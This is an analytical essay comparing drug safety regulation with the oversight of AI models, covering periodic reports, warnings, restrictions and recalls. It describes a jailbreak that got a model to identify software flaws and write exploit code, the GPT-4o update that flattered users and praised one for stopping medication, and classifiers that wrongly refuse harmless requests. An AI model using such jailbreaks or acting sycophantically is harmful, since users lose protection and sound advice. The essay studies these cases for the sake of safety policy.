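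Periodic reports are slow. If a harm occurs on the first day of a six-month period, it can take up to 182 days to reach the data lock point, another 70 for the report and another 105 for the assessment. The harm would be almost a year old when PRAC considered it, or about three and a half years old if the interval were three years. Companies therefore have to report urgent problems separately, and the periodic report is better suited to finding patterns and revisiting old judgements.

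Companies and assessors also complain about the work. A report can run to hundreds of pages, much of it repeating information that regulators already have. In recent years, roughly one assessment in five has led to a change in the authorisation, and suspensions have been very rare. If each report takes 300 hours to write and assess, that is about 1,500 hours per change. If routine signal detection would have led to half of those changes anyway, the figure rises to about 3,000 hours for each change that depended on a report.

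The other 80 reports still have some value, since a doctor benefits from knowing that somebody has looked again and found nothing new. But the finding is a good argument for spending less time on drugs with long and stable records. The EU has partly done this. It no longer asks for lists of individual cases it already holds, and since 2012 it has exempted most generic drugs unless there is a particular concern.

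### What AI developers report

AI developers produce several documents that overlap with parts of a PBRER:

| Document | When | Who receives it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | At release | Public | Tests of a new model |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | Public, with redactions | Catastrophic risks |
| Model report under the EU's Code of Practice | Before release, then at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | AI Office | Large-scale ("systemic") risks |
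| California transparency report | Before release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | Capabilities, limits and safety assessments |
| California internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models |

System cards can be long and candid, but they mostly describe a model before many people have used it. They resemble the file a drug company submits for approval more than the Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Reports (PBRERs) it submits afterward.

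Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026. They cover what its models can do, how they could contribute to a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. The reports are the closest AI practice comes to an integrated conclusion, but they address only a short list of extreme dangers. The format does not require the company to report that a model has begun giving worse medical advice. Anthropic can also change the reports' contents or timing, because they are part of its own policy.

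California's quarterly summaries cover the risks of AI developers using their own unreleased models internally. Developers use these models to write code and do research, and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test. Drug regulation hardly has to consider this kind of risk, because drug companies don't use their own drugs to run their laboratories. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the duty to submit summaries applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also review their published safety frameworks at least once a year. The summaries go to the state, not the public, and the law doesn't prescribe a format, so officials may struggle to compare them across quarters or companies.

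The EU's model report has the most similar timetable. A developer that has signed the Code must explain in the report why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and must update the report every six months, or sooner if that explanation no longer holds. But it can skip the six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model within a month. This exception saves work on a model that is about to be replaced, but people may keep using the old model for a year. Launching a new drug doesn't exempt a drug company from reporting on an old one.

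### Who answers for an AI model?

Some AI developers have named safety officers. Since 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees its safety policy. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to divide responsibility for systemic risk among senior staff, and the executive who monitors that risk shouldn't also run research or product development. That separation is stricter than anything in the QPPV guidance. But the executive doesn't have to be on call for regulators, and the Code doesn't specify rights like the QPPV's to search the company's database or trigger an audit.

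The AI Act also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there to keep documents and respond to the AI Office. The representative can be a company, so it may do little more than provide an EU address. California instead protects employees who work on critical safety risks. They can report serious dangers or violations of the law and sue if the developer retaliates, according to National Law Review. This helps when an employee already knows that something is wrong, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for looking for problems.

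Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. The Commission can require a developer to supply documents and other information by a set date. If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's normal interface or other technical means. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can prompt an evaluation by raising an alert. Developers that refuse information or access risk fines on the same scale as those that fail to report a serious incident. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the rules.

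The Commission's power to test models goes beyond the powers of a drug safety inspector, who checks how the company handles reports but doesn't test the drug. But the Act sets up no routine inspections of how developers collect and assess reports of harm. Suppose a developer had 80,000 unread messages from users who said a chatbot had hurt them or a relative. The Commission could demand the messages, but it could also test the model for months without learning that they existed.

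AI developers could easily lose reports of harm the way Roche did. One user might click a "bad response" button and explain why, another might email customer support, and a business customer might tell its sales contact. Unless someone is responsible for collecting these reports, the safety team may see none of them. The AI Office could use its information powers to ask each developer for a short equivalent of the master file, listing every channel for reporting harm, who reads the reports, how long that takes and how many are waiting.

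### A one-page report for an AI model

The draft below adapts the PBRER to a chatbot. The service and its figures are invented, and the last column shows who has the real information today.

| Section | Invented entry | Availability today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product and period | Versions 4.0 to 4.2; 1 January to 30 June; due 8 September | Version names public; smaller changes often private |
| 2. Exposure | 45 million weekly users; 2 billion conversations, 15% through other companies' products and 4% about health | Some totals public; breakdowns mostly private; nobody counts people affected by someone else's use |
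| 3. Changes made for safety | Version 4.0 replaced after errors in children's medicine doses | Partly public |
| 4. Reports of harm | 6,200 from all channels, 140 of them serious; 300 unread | Private, with no common definitions |
| 5. Signals | New: encouragement of self-harm. Ongoing: false legal citations. Closed: one suspected rise in insecure code | Mostly private |
| 6. New evidence | Two internal studies and four by outside researchers | Partly public, mainly at release |
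| 7. Safeguards | Filter caught 88% of dangerous test requests and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones | Partly public; performance in real use mostly private |
| 8. Benefits | Pupils given access scored 3% higher than those who waited | Measured for a few tasks; nobody measures it across all uses |
| 9. Conclusion | Keep on sale; limit long conversations for minors while the self-harm signal is open; signed by a named officer | Public for some catastrophic risks only |

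A developer could fill in most of sections 1 to 7 from records it already has. It would first need to agree on definitions with other developers, or one company's 140 serious reports would mean something different from another's.

The signals section would also need rules about evidence. Suppose reviewers read 200,000 randomly chosen conversations from each of two versions and find that the old version encouraged self-harm in 20 and the new one in 30. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time, so the signal should stay open. If they read a million from each and found 100 and 150, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The rate would have risen by only 0.5 per 10,000 conversations, but over 2 billion conversations that would mean 100,000 more such cases. A developer can enlarge its sample within weeks, so it would have little excuse for leaving such a signal open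 from one report to the next.

Exposure is harder to define for a chatbot than for a pill. Forty-five million weekly users over 26 weeks make about 1.2 billion user-weeks, but a user-week can range from a single question about pasta to 20 hours of conversation with a lonely teenager. If harm comes mainly from heavy use, an average over all users will hide it. The report should therefore show how many people use the service lightly and how many use it heavily, much as a PBRER separates patients by dose. These figures would still leave out people who are affected by the model but never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV it ranked.

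The largest gap is in measuring benefits. Developers can count how often people return, but people also return to things that harm them. A better method would be to offer, for example, a new tutoring feature to a randomly chosen half of the schools that want it, and to the other half a term later. Comparing the two groups' exam results at the end of the first term would show whether the feature helped. Companies already run experiments like this to find out which version of a product people use more. But each experiment would measure only one feature's benefit to one group of users, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

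No developer could complete section 8 properly now, but the form should still include it and accept "not measured" as an entry. The conclusion in section 9 depends on section 8, so someone who reads that the benefits outweigh the harms should be able to see that nobody has measured the benefits.

The EU's default intervals wouldn't suit this report because they lengthen as evidence accumulates on a product that doesn't change. A chatbot's developer should report every six months for as long as it keeps changing the model, and each report should separate the results by version. If all developers used the same data lock point, the AI Office could read their reports side by side, as PRAC does when several companies sell the same drug. It could then check whether a problem that one developer calls isolated has also appeared at the others.

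## Do warnings and restrictions change what people do?

When regulators conclude that a drug is riskier than they had thought, they usually leave it on sale and try to change how people use it. Their main tools, from mildest to strictest, are:

| Measure | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Label change | Adds a risk or precaution to the prescribing information | Doctors reading the new text and remembering it |
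| Letter to doctors | Draws attention to the change | Doctors opening the letter and acting on it |
| Boxed warning | Puts the risk in a box at the top of the label | Doctors and patients taking it more seriously than the rest of the label |
| Restricted distribution | Limits who can prescribe, dispense or receive the drug | Pharmacists refusing to dispense unless the conditions are met |

The FDA restricts distribution through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which it has been able to require since 2007. The acne drug isotretinoin, for example, has a REMS because it causes severe birth defects. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all register, and women who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests to keep getting the drug. Pharmacists won't dispense it to an unregistered patient, which makes the restriction harder to overlook than a boxed warning.

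### Warnings that doctors ignored

Cisapride, a drug for night-time heartburn, could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the boxed warning to say that these people should not take it, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors. In *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000) used patient records from two managed care organisations and a state Medicaid programme to compare 24,840 people who took cisapride in the year before the change with 22,459 who took it in the year after.

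Before the warning, 26%, 30% and 60% of cisapride users at the three sites should not have been taking the drug, compared with 24%, 28% and 58% afterwards. A drop of two percentage points would mean only about 450 fewer people at risk among those who used it after the warning. There was also little improvement among patients who started cisapride after the warning, so habit doesn't explain the small size of the drop.

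By the end of 1999, cisapride was associated with 341 reports of abnormal heart rhythms, including 80 deaths, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). The manufacturer ended general sales in the US in July 2000 but kept a restricted programme for patients whom other treatments hadn't helped. Britain also suspended the drug, and Pink Sheet quotes British regulators as saying that earlier warnings had "only had a limited effect".

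The FDA had a similar experience with troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver. In October 1997, it added a warning and advice to test patients' liver enzymes, then strengthened both that December. Letters to doctors followed in December and the next July, according to *Troglitazone to remain on shelves for now*. In a study published in 2001, David Graham and his colleagues checked the insurance records of 7,603 patients. The share tested before starting the drug rose from 15% to about 45% over the series of warnings, but fewer than 5% of patients had all the recommended tests by their third month.

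Repeated tests are hard to keep up. If a patient has a 50% chance of getting each monthly test, the chance of getting four in a row is about 6%. Troglitazone left the US market in March 2000, after 90 reported cases of liver failure.

A review of 49 studies published between 1990 and 2010 on FDA risk communications found that when the FDA advised closer monitoring, doctors tended to prescribe less of the drug but increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced use in other groups too. It is easier for a doctor to stop prescribing a drug than to check each patient's other medicines or arrange a series of tests, so a warning meant to make treatment safer may only reduce the drug's use.

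### The antidepressant warnings

This happened on a large scale with antidepressants. In 2003 British regulators said that patients under 18 should not take paroxetine, and the FDA issued the first of several public advisories about antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in young people. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning for all antidepressants, and in May 2007 it extended the warning to young adults.

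The evidence came from trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents. According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, 4% of those on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and none died by suicide. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, report that specialists reclassified the events without knowing which treatment each patient had received, so biased coding is unlikely to explain the difference.

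The largest publicly funded trial found the same risk. Of 109 adolescents on fluoxetine (Prozac), 10 had a suicidal event in the first 12 weeks, compared with 3 of 112 on placebo. But about 61% of the fluoxetine group improved markedly, compared with 35% on placebo.

These trials did not establish the effect on actual suicides. Most of the events were suicidal thoughts rather than attempts, and the researchers had not designed the trials to measure suicide risk. Many trials also excluded patients who were already suicidal, and trial staff saw the participants often. Patients in ordinary practice get less attention, which could increase the danger, but they are also sicker, which could increase the benefit.

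The FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, not to stop treating them. The 2004 warning recommended seven visits in the first 12 weeks: one a week for the first four weeks, one every other week for the next four, and one at 12 weeks.

### What happened after the warnings

In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) used the records of 11 US health plans from 2000 to 2010. They fitted a trend to the years before the warnings, projected it forward, and compared the projection with what happened. They couldn't reliably identify suicide attempts from the records, so they instead counted hospital and emergency visits for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, which include tranquillisers and antidepressants. The table shows the changes in the second year after the warnings.

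| Age | Antidepressant use | Psychotropic poisonings (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% (4.9% to 38.5%) |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% (26.9% to 40.4%) |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (−6.5% to 16.9%) |

Poisonings rose by 2 per 100,000 adolescents and 4 per 100,000 young adults, or about 77 extra poisonings among the 2.5 million young people studied. Suicides did not change in any age group. Lu and colleagues suggested that untreated depression might have caused the extra poisonings.

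The journal that published the study printed seven critical letters, according to The BMJ's *Antidepressants, FDA warnings, and suicide under the microscope . . . again* (2014). Most of the dispute was about using poisonings to measure suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues had cited a validation study in which 79.7% of such poisonings were suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure was for Canada and that the same study's American figure was 67.2%. The psychiatrist Mark Olfson, quoted by PsychiatryOnline (2014), noted that accidental poisonings from stimulants were rising at the time.

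If 67 of every 100 poisonings were suicide attempts, the other 33 would have had to increase by about two-thirds to explain a 22% rise on their own. That would be a large change in two years, but drug misuse can grow quickly. The measure also misses about 60% of suicide attempts, though this matters less for a comparison over time if that share stays the same.

Some of the critics' other arguments are weaker. Spielmans and colleagues are right that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point, but the figure is misleading. Without the warnings, only about 2.3% of adolescents would have filled a prescription in a given quarter, so a fall of 0.7 points was nearly a third. They also say it is illogical that fewer prescriptions would lead to more overdoses, but most of the poisonings in the validation study involved tranquillisers, which a teenager could get from a parent's medicine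 cabinet.

The adult figures are a more serious problem for the theory that lost treatment caused the poisonings. Among adolescents, there was one extra poisoning for about every 350 fewer antidepressant users. Adults had the largest absolute fall in use, 1,621 per 100,000, so the same ratio would predict 4 to 5 extra poisonings per 100,000. Lu and colleagues found about 0.5, with an upper limit of 1.6. Adolescent girls don't fit the theory well either. Their antidepressant use fell by 35%, more than boys' did, but their poisonings barely changed while boys' doubled. Adults and girls who lost treatment may have been less ill, but the study can't show this because it has no data linking individual patients' treatment to their poisonings.

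### The 2024 review

In *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what followed the warnings and kept the 11 that met their standards for reducing bias. The Hospitalist reports that in these studies, doctors' visits for depression fell by 20% to 40% and antidepressant use by 20% to 50%. Only one study measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely, and it found no increase. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the reviewers urged caution about that result because so little research existed.

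Soumerai and colleagues also reported marked increases in poisonings and suicides, and called on the FDA to re-evaluate the warnings. Three of the reviewers, including Soumerai, had worked on the 2014 study, and the poisoning results rely on the same disputed measure. The 2014 study found no change in suicides, so the claim that suicides increased depends on other research, mainly an analysis of national death records.

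The main objections to this kind of evidence predate the review. Spielmans and colleagues argue that studies of national trends can't separate the effect of prescribing from the effects of unemployment, drug use or access to guns. They add that in more recent US data, youth suicides and antidepressant prescribing both rose. This is the opposite of what the undertreatment theory predicts, though it can't separate causes either. Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020), in *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, similarly say that opponents of the warnings cited such studies misleadingly.

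The fall in prescribing may also have been temporary in some countries. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that use of SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, changed after the warnings in Britain and the Netherlands but still doubled between 2000 and 2010.

The trials established that antidepressants increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in some young people during the first months. It is also well established that American doctors treated less depression after the warnings, including in adults, whom the early warnings did not cover. Whether this caused more suicide attempts or deaths is still disputed, and the evidence is suggestive at best. The FDA has good reason to keep the risk on the label, but it has little evidence that the boxed warning led to closer monitoring, as intended. That is a reason to test other ways of presenting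 the risk.

### Warnings and restrictions that regulators removed

A boxed warning can stay in place for years after a false alarm. In 2009 the FDA put one on varenicline (Chantix), a drug that helps people stop smoking, after reports of suicidal thoughts and aggression. But quitting can itself cause low mood and irritability, so the reports couldn't show whether the drug was responsible.

The trial the FDA required enrolled 8,144 smokers, about half with a history of psychiatric illness. Among smokers without such a history, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a significant psychiatric problem, compared with 2.4% on placebo. Among smokers with such a history, the rates were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December 2016.

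The warning probably did harm while it lasted. Near the end of treatment, about 34% of people on varenicline had stopped smoking, compared with 23% on nicotine patches. If the warning led 10,000 smokers to choose patches instead, about 1,000 fewer would have stopped by then, although some of those 1,000 would have relapsed later even on varenicline.

The case of menopausal hormone therapy is less clear. The FDA added boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia in 2003, after a large trial of women whose average age was 63. Many women start treatment about ten years younger, and the same warnings appeared on low-dose vaginal products that release very little hormone into the blood. In November 2025 the FDA said it would remove those warnings but keep one about cancer of the womb on some oestrogen-only products. Unlike with varenicline, no new trial had settled the question,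 and critics objected that the FDA had consulted a hand-picked panel instead of a regular advisory committee. The change is easier to defend for vaginal products than for long-term use of tablets.

Restrictions can also outlast their usefulness. The schizophrenia drug clozapine can dangerously reduce white blood cells, so US pharmacies could dispense it only if doctors had reported recent blood tests. The FDA still recommends the tests, but it ended the reporting requirement in 2025 because it judged that the paperwork was keeping patients from a drug they needed.

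### Warnings and restrictions for AI

AI developers describe a model's known weaknesses in its system card, which resembles a drug label. System cards are written mostly for specialists, and few users are likely to read them. Notices that appear during a conversation are more visible, but developers can let them disappear. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of language models and found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from 2022 models and about 1% of answers from 2025 models. They didn't measure whether the disclaimers changed what people did, and the evidence from drugs gives little reason to assume so.

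A developer can also enforce a restriction in software, by training a model to refuse certain requests or running a classifier that blocks dangerous questions and answers. A drug label can't enforce its restrictions. The nearest equivalent for cisapride would have been a pharmacy computer that rejected every cisapride prescription for a patient taking a medicine that interacts dangerously with it.

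Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested classifiers that block conversations, using 10,000 artificial attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Of these attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. In ordinary use, the classifiers blocked an additional 0.38% of conversations. On a service with ten million conversations a day, that would be 38,000 more refusals daily, many of them to people with harmless questions. Like the fall in antidepressant treatment among adults, these refusals affect people who were not the target.

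Tiered access can reduce this problem when a request's danger depends on who makes it. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask how to exploit a flaw in the hospital's software. OpenAI makes the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuse advanced cyber requests and gives the full functions only to selected testers. This resembles a REMS and has the same drawback, since a small hospital may need the tool but lack the staff to apply for it. Tiered access also depends on checking identities, because a criminal who stole an approved user's password would get the same access.

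Users can respond to a restriction by going elsewhere. The best evidence comes from a much broader measure, Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass internet blocks increased. A limit on one function might affect ordinary users less, but someone determined to misuse a model has more reason to look for another. If the restricted model is far ahead of others, the restriction could prevent misuse until they catch up, but it may cause only a short delay if an open-weight model is nearly as capable.

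The FDA issued the antidepressant warning to everyone at once, so researchers have spent two decades arguing about what would have happened without it. A developer could avoid this problem by testing a warning on a random half of its users, as it can with a new version of a model. It still couldn't tell from its logs whether someone who stopped asking dangerous questions had given up or switched to another company's model. It could survey users in both groups, but people with bad intentions would be the least likely to answer honestly. Developers could also compare the total number of dangerous questions across their services.

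## Can a deployed AI model be recalled like a drug or a device?

When warnings and restrictions don't make a product safe enough, a company or regulator can take it away from its users. An AI developer can do this within hours if the model runs only on servers the developer controls, but can't do it at all once it has published the model's weights.

### Recall, correction, suspension and withdrawal

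The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the FDA to take legal action. A removal takes the product away from where people use it, while a correction fixes it there, for example by repairing it, changing its settings or relabelling it. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a recalled implant may stay in the patient because taking it out can be riskier than leaving it in.

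A withdrawal ends a product's sale, as when Merck stopped selling Vioxx. A suspension stops sales until the company meets certain conditions, like those Europe set for rosiglitazone. (The FDA also uses "market withdrawal" in a narrower sense, for removing or correcting a product over a minor violation or none.)

Adding a filter to an AI model is a correction. A rollback, which replaces the model with an earlier version, is more like removing a faulty product and giving every user the previous one. Holding back a release is not a recall, because the public doesn't yet have the model. In 2026, for example, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

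### How a US recall works

The FDA puts each recall in one of three classes, which FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* sets out:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the product is unlikely to cause any harm.

Usually the company decides to recall a product and tells the FDA, which reviews the plan and assigns the recall a class. The FDA can also request a recall, but it can order one only for certain products. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* lists medical devices, biological products, food, infant formula and tobacco among them, and has a separate procedure for controlled substances such as opioids. The FDA has no general power to order recalls of prescription drugs. It can ask a court to seize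 them or start proceedings to withdraw their approval, and the health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, as the secretary did in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin.

If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a medical device will cause serious harm or death, it can order the company to stop distributing the device and alert doctors. The company can have a hearing within ten days, after which the agency can extend the order to a recall. The FDA has rarely needed to order a recall, because companies nearly always act first.

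After sending a recall notice, companies carry out effectiveness checks, in which they contact some or all of the hospitals, pharmacies or other customers on their list to ask whether they received the notice and acted on it. The FDA's standard levels include checking every customer, 10% of them, 2% or none. Suppose a company sends a notice to 1,000 hospitals and 50 never act on it. A 2% check covers 20 hospitals and has about a 36% chance of missing all 50. A 10% check has less than a 1% chance of missing them all.

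The company also has to know where the products are. Most devices sold in the US now carry a unique device identifier, a code with a fixed part for the maker and model and a variable part for details such as the lot or serial number. If a hospital scans the code into each patient's record, it can take just minutes to find everyone with an implant from a faulty lot; otherwise, staff may have to read through old operation notes. US insurance claims generally don't include the code, which limits what the FDA can learn about particular devices from claims data.

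### How drugs came to be withdrawn

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. Liver damage was the most common reason, and deaths contributed to a quarter of the withdrawals.

The evidence was usually thin. For 330 of the 462 drugs (71%), the best evidence available before the first withdrawal was case reports. A randomised trial or systematic review supported the decision for only 33 (7%). Reliance on case reports has declined, from 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the last group contains only 26 drugs. A few striking cases can be enough to justify a withdrawal, so these figures don't show that regulators acted too readily. But because the review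 covers only withdrawn drugs, it can't show how often similar reports were false alarms.

The median time from the first published report of a reaction to the first withdrawal anywhere was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years, but a quarter took more than eight. Newer drugs were withdrawn sooner after launch, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute mainly to earlier first reports, since the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently fall. The apparent improvement is also partly an artefact, because a drug launched in 2005 could appear in the review only if it was withdrawn within nine years, so slower withdrawals of recent drugs are missing.

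Countries also disagreed about which drugs to withdraw. Only 43 of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Some of that difference may be harmless, because a country can't withdraw a drug it never approved, and Onakpoya and colleagues didn't know where each drug had been approved. But African countries, many of which lack the staff to monitor drugs, withdrew far fewer than European ones. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* found that some governments list withdrawn drugs among the medicines their health systems most need.

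### The Philips breathing machines

People with sleep apnoea stop breathing repeatedly at night, and many use a machine that keeps their airway open with pressurised air. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of these machines, along with ventilators that keep seriously ill patients alive. The foam that muffled their noise could crumble, so users might inhale particles or chemicals from it. Philips counted about 5.5 million affected machines. Other counts reach 15 million, probably because they include older machines no longer in use. The FDA classified the recall as Class I.

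Philips had known about the problem for years. FDA inspectors found that the company had discussed the foam's breakdown with a supplier in 2015. In 2023 ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* reported that Philips had received more than 3,700 complaints over 11 years without passing them promptly to the FDA. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports of foam breakdown. From then until the end of 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports, which mentioned 561 deaths.

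Reports rose from about three a year to about 3,500 a month, and the foam can't have deteriorated that much faster. Philips reviewed old complaints, and news of the recall prompted new reports. Many users were already ill, so the 561 reports don't show that the foam killed anyone. Philips later published tests that found appreciable harm unlikely for most machines, but the FDA said in October 2023 that the testing was inadequate. The earlier complaints were better evidence than the later reports because they described crumbling foam before anyone had heard of a recall.

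The recall then put patients at risk in another way. Philips told people with sleep apnoea machines to stop using them, while the FDA advised them to talk to their doctors first. Many could not get a replacement for a year or more, partly because a chip shortage limited rival makers' production. Untreated sleep apnoea roughly doubles the risk of a car crash. If 100,000 drivers went without treatment for a year and their crash rate rose from 3% to 6%, they would have 3,000 extra crashes. Patients who depended on a ventilator had to keep using it because stopping could be fatal.

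Philips also had trouble reaching patients, since it had sold most machines through equipment suppliers and often didn't know who had them. In March 2022 the FDA ordered it to notify patients again because many still hadn't heard about the recall. In some repaired ventilators, the replacement foam came loose and could block the flow of air.

### The GPT-4o rollback and retirement

An AI developer can reach all its users much faster than a drug or device maker can. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with whatever they said. In one widely shared conversation it praised a user for stopping their medication. On the evening of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about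 24 hours.

Three days from release to rollback is very fast compared with a drug or device recall, but users found the problem, mostly by posting their conversations online. OpenAI's tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the model anyway, and later admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy.

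GPT-4o was also hard to retire. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, including some who thought of the model as a friend, and within about a day OpenAI promised to restore it for paying subscribers. This brought back a known weakness, since GPT-4o had given sycophantic answers 14.5% of the time in OpenAI's tests with questions designed to invite flattery, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5.

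OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is hundreds of thousands of people. By then several families had sued the company, claiming that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. OpenAI presented the removal as an ordinary retirement, not a safety measure, and the decision again drew protests. Nobody has measured whether losing the model harmed the people most attached to it. A developer that retires such a model could at least give notice and watch for reports of distress, as doctors do when they take patients off a drug after years of use.

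### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

OpenAI chose to roll back GPT-4o, but in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take a model offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards). They used it to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

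Amazon warned officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also called them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m. on Friday they gave it 90 minutes to comply, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a formal order. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's warning.

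The order was an export control that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the models would have to go offline, Lutnick told him that was the goal.

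Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the jailbreak. An official told Axios that two federal agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, found the first changes inadequate and that Anthropic had to make more. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, after about 19 days.

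The suspension ended with what the FDA would call a correction, which had side effects. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. One group of testers said Fable's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, but according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, nobody has verified the result.

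Whether the danger justified the suspension is disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system would ask. Fortune (2026) reports that officials maintained the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access itself.

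On the public evidence, this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and the government hasn't published its own tests. Anthropic and the government also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. The FDA's classes give companies and officials a common scale, and Anthropic has since proposed one for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much an attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure. Anthropic has an interest in that result because it had just lost its best product for 19 days, so someone other than the developers should set the thresholds.

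The procedure was worse than the one for devices. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The FDA's power over devices suggests that such a process could be quick, since the agency can stop distribution at once and hear the company's objections within days.

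### Rolling back a model

| Case | First warning | Action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users' complaints, from about 25 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | About 3 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon's call to officials, 11 June 2026 | Access ended 12 June | About a day |
| Philips machines | Discussion with supplier, 2015 | Recall, June 2021 | More than 5 years |
| Drugs launched after 1960 | First published report | First withdrawal | Median 3 years |

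The times aren't strictly comparable, because one published report of a drug reaction is much weaker evidence than a jailbreak that anyone can repeat. Removal also works differently, because a developer that hosts its own model can redirect every request to another version with one change on its servers. It doesn't have to find users or wait for them to act, and it can check its logs to see whether the change worked, so it hardly needs effectiveness checks. If cloud companies also host the model, each of them has to make the change. Anthropic restored Fable on its own services first and then had to arrange its return with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

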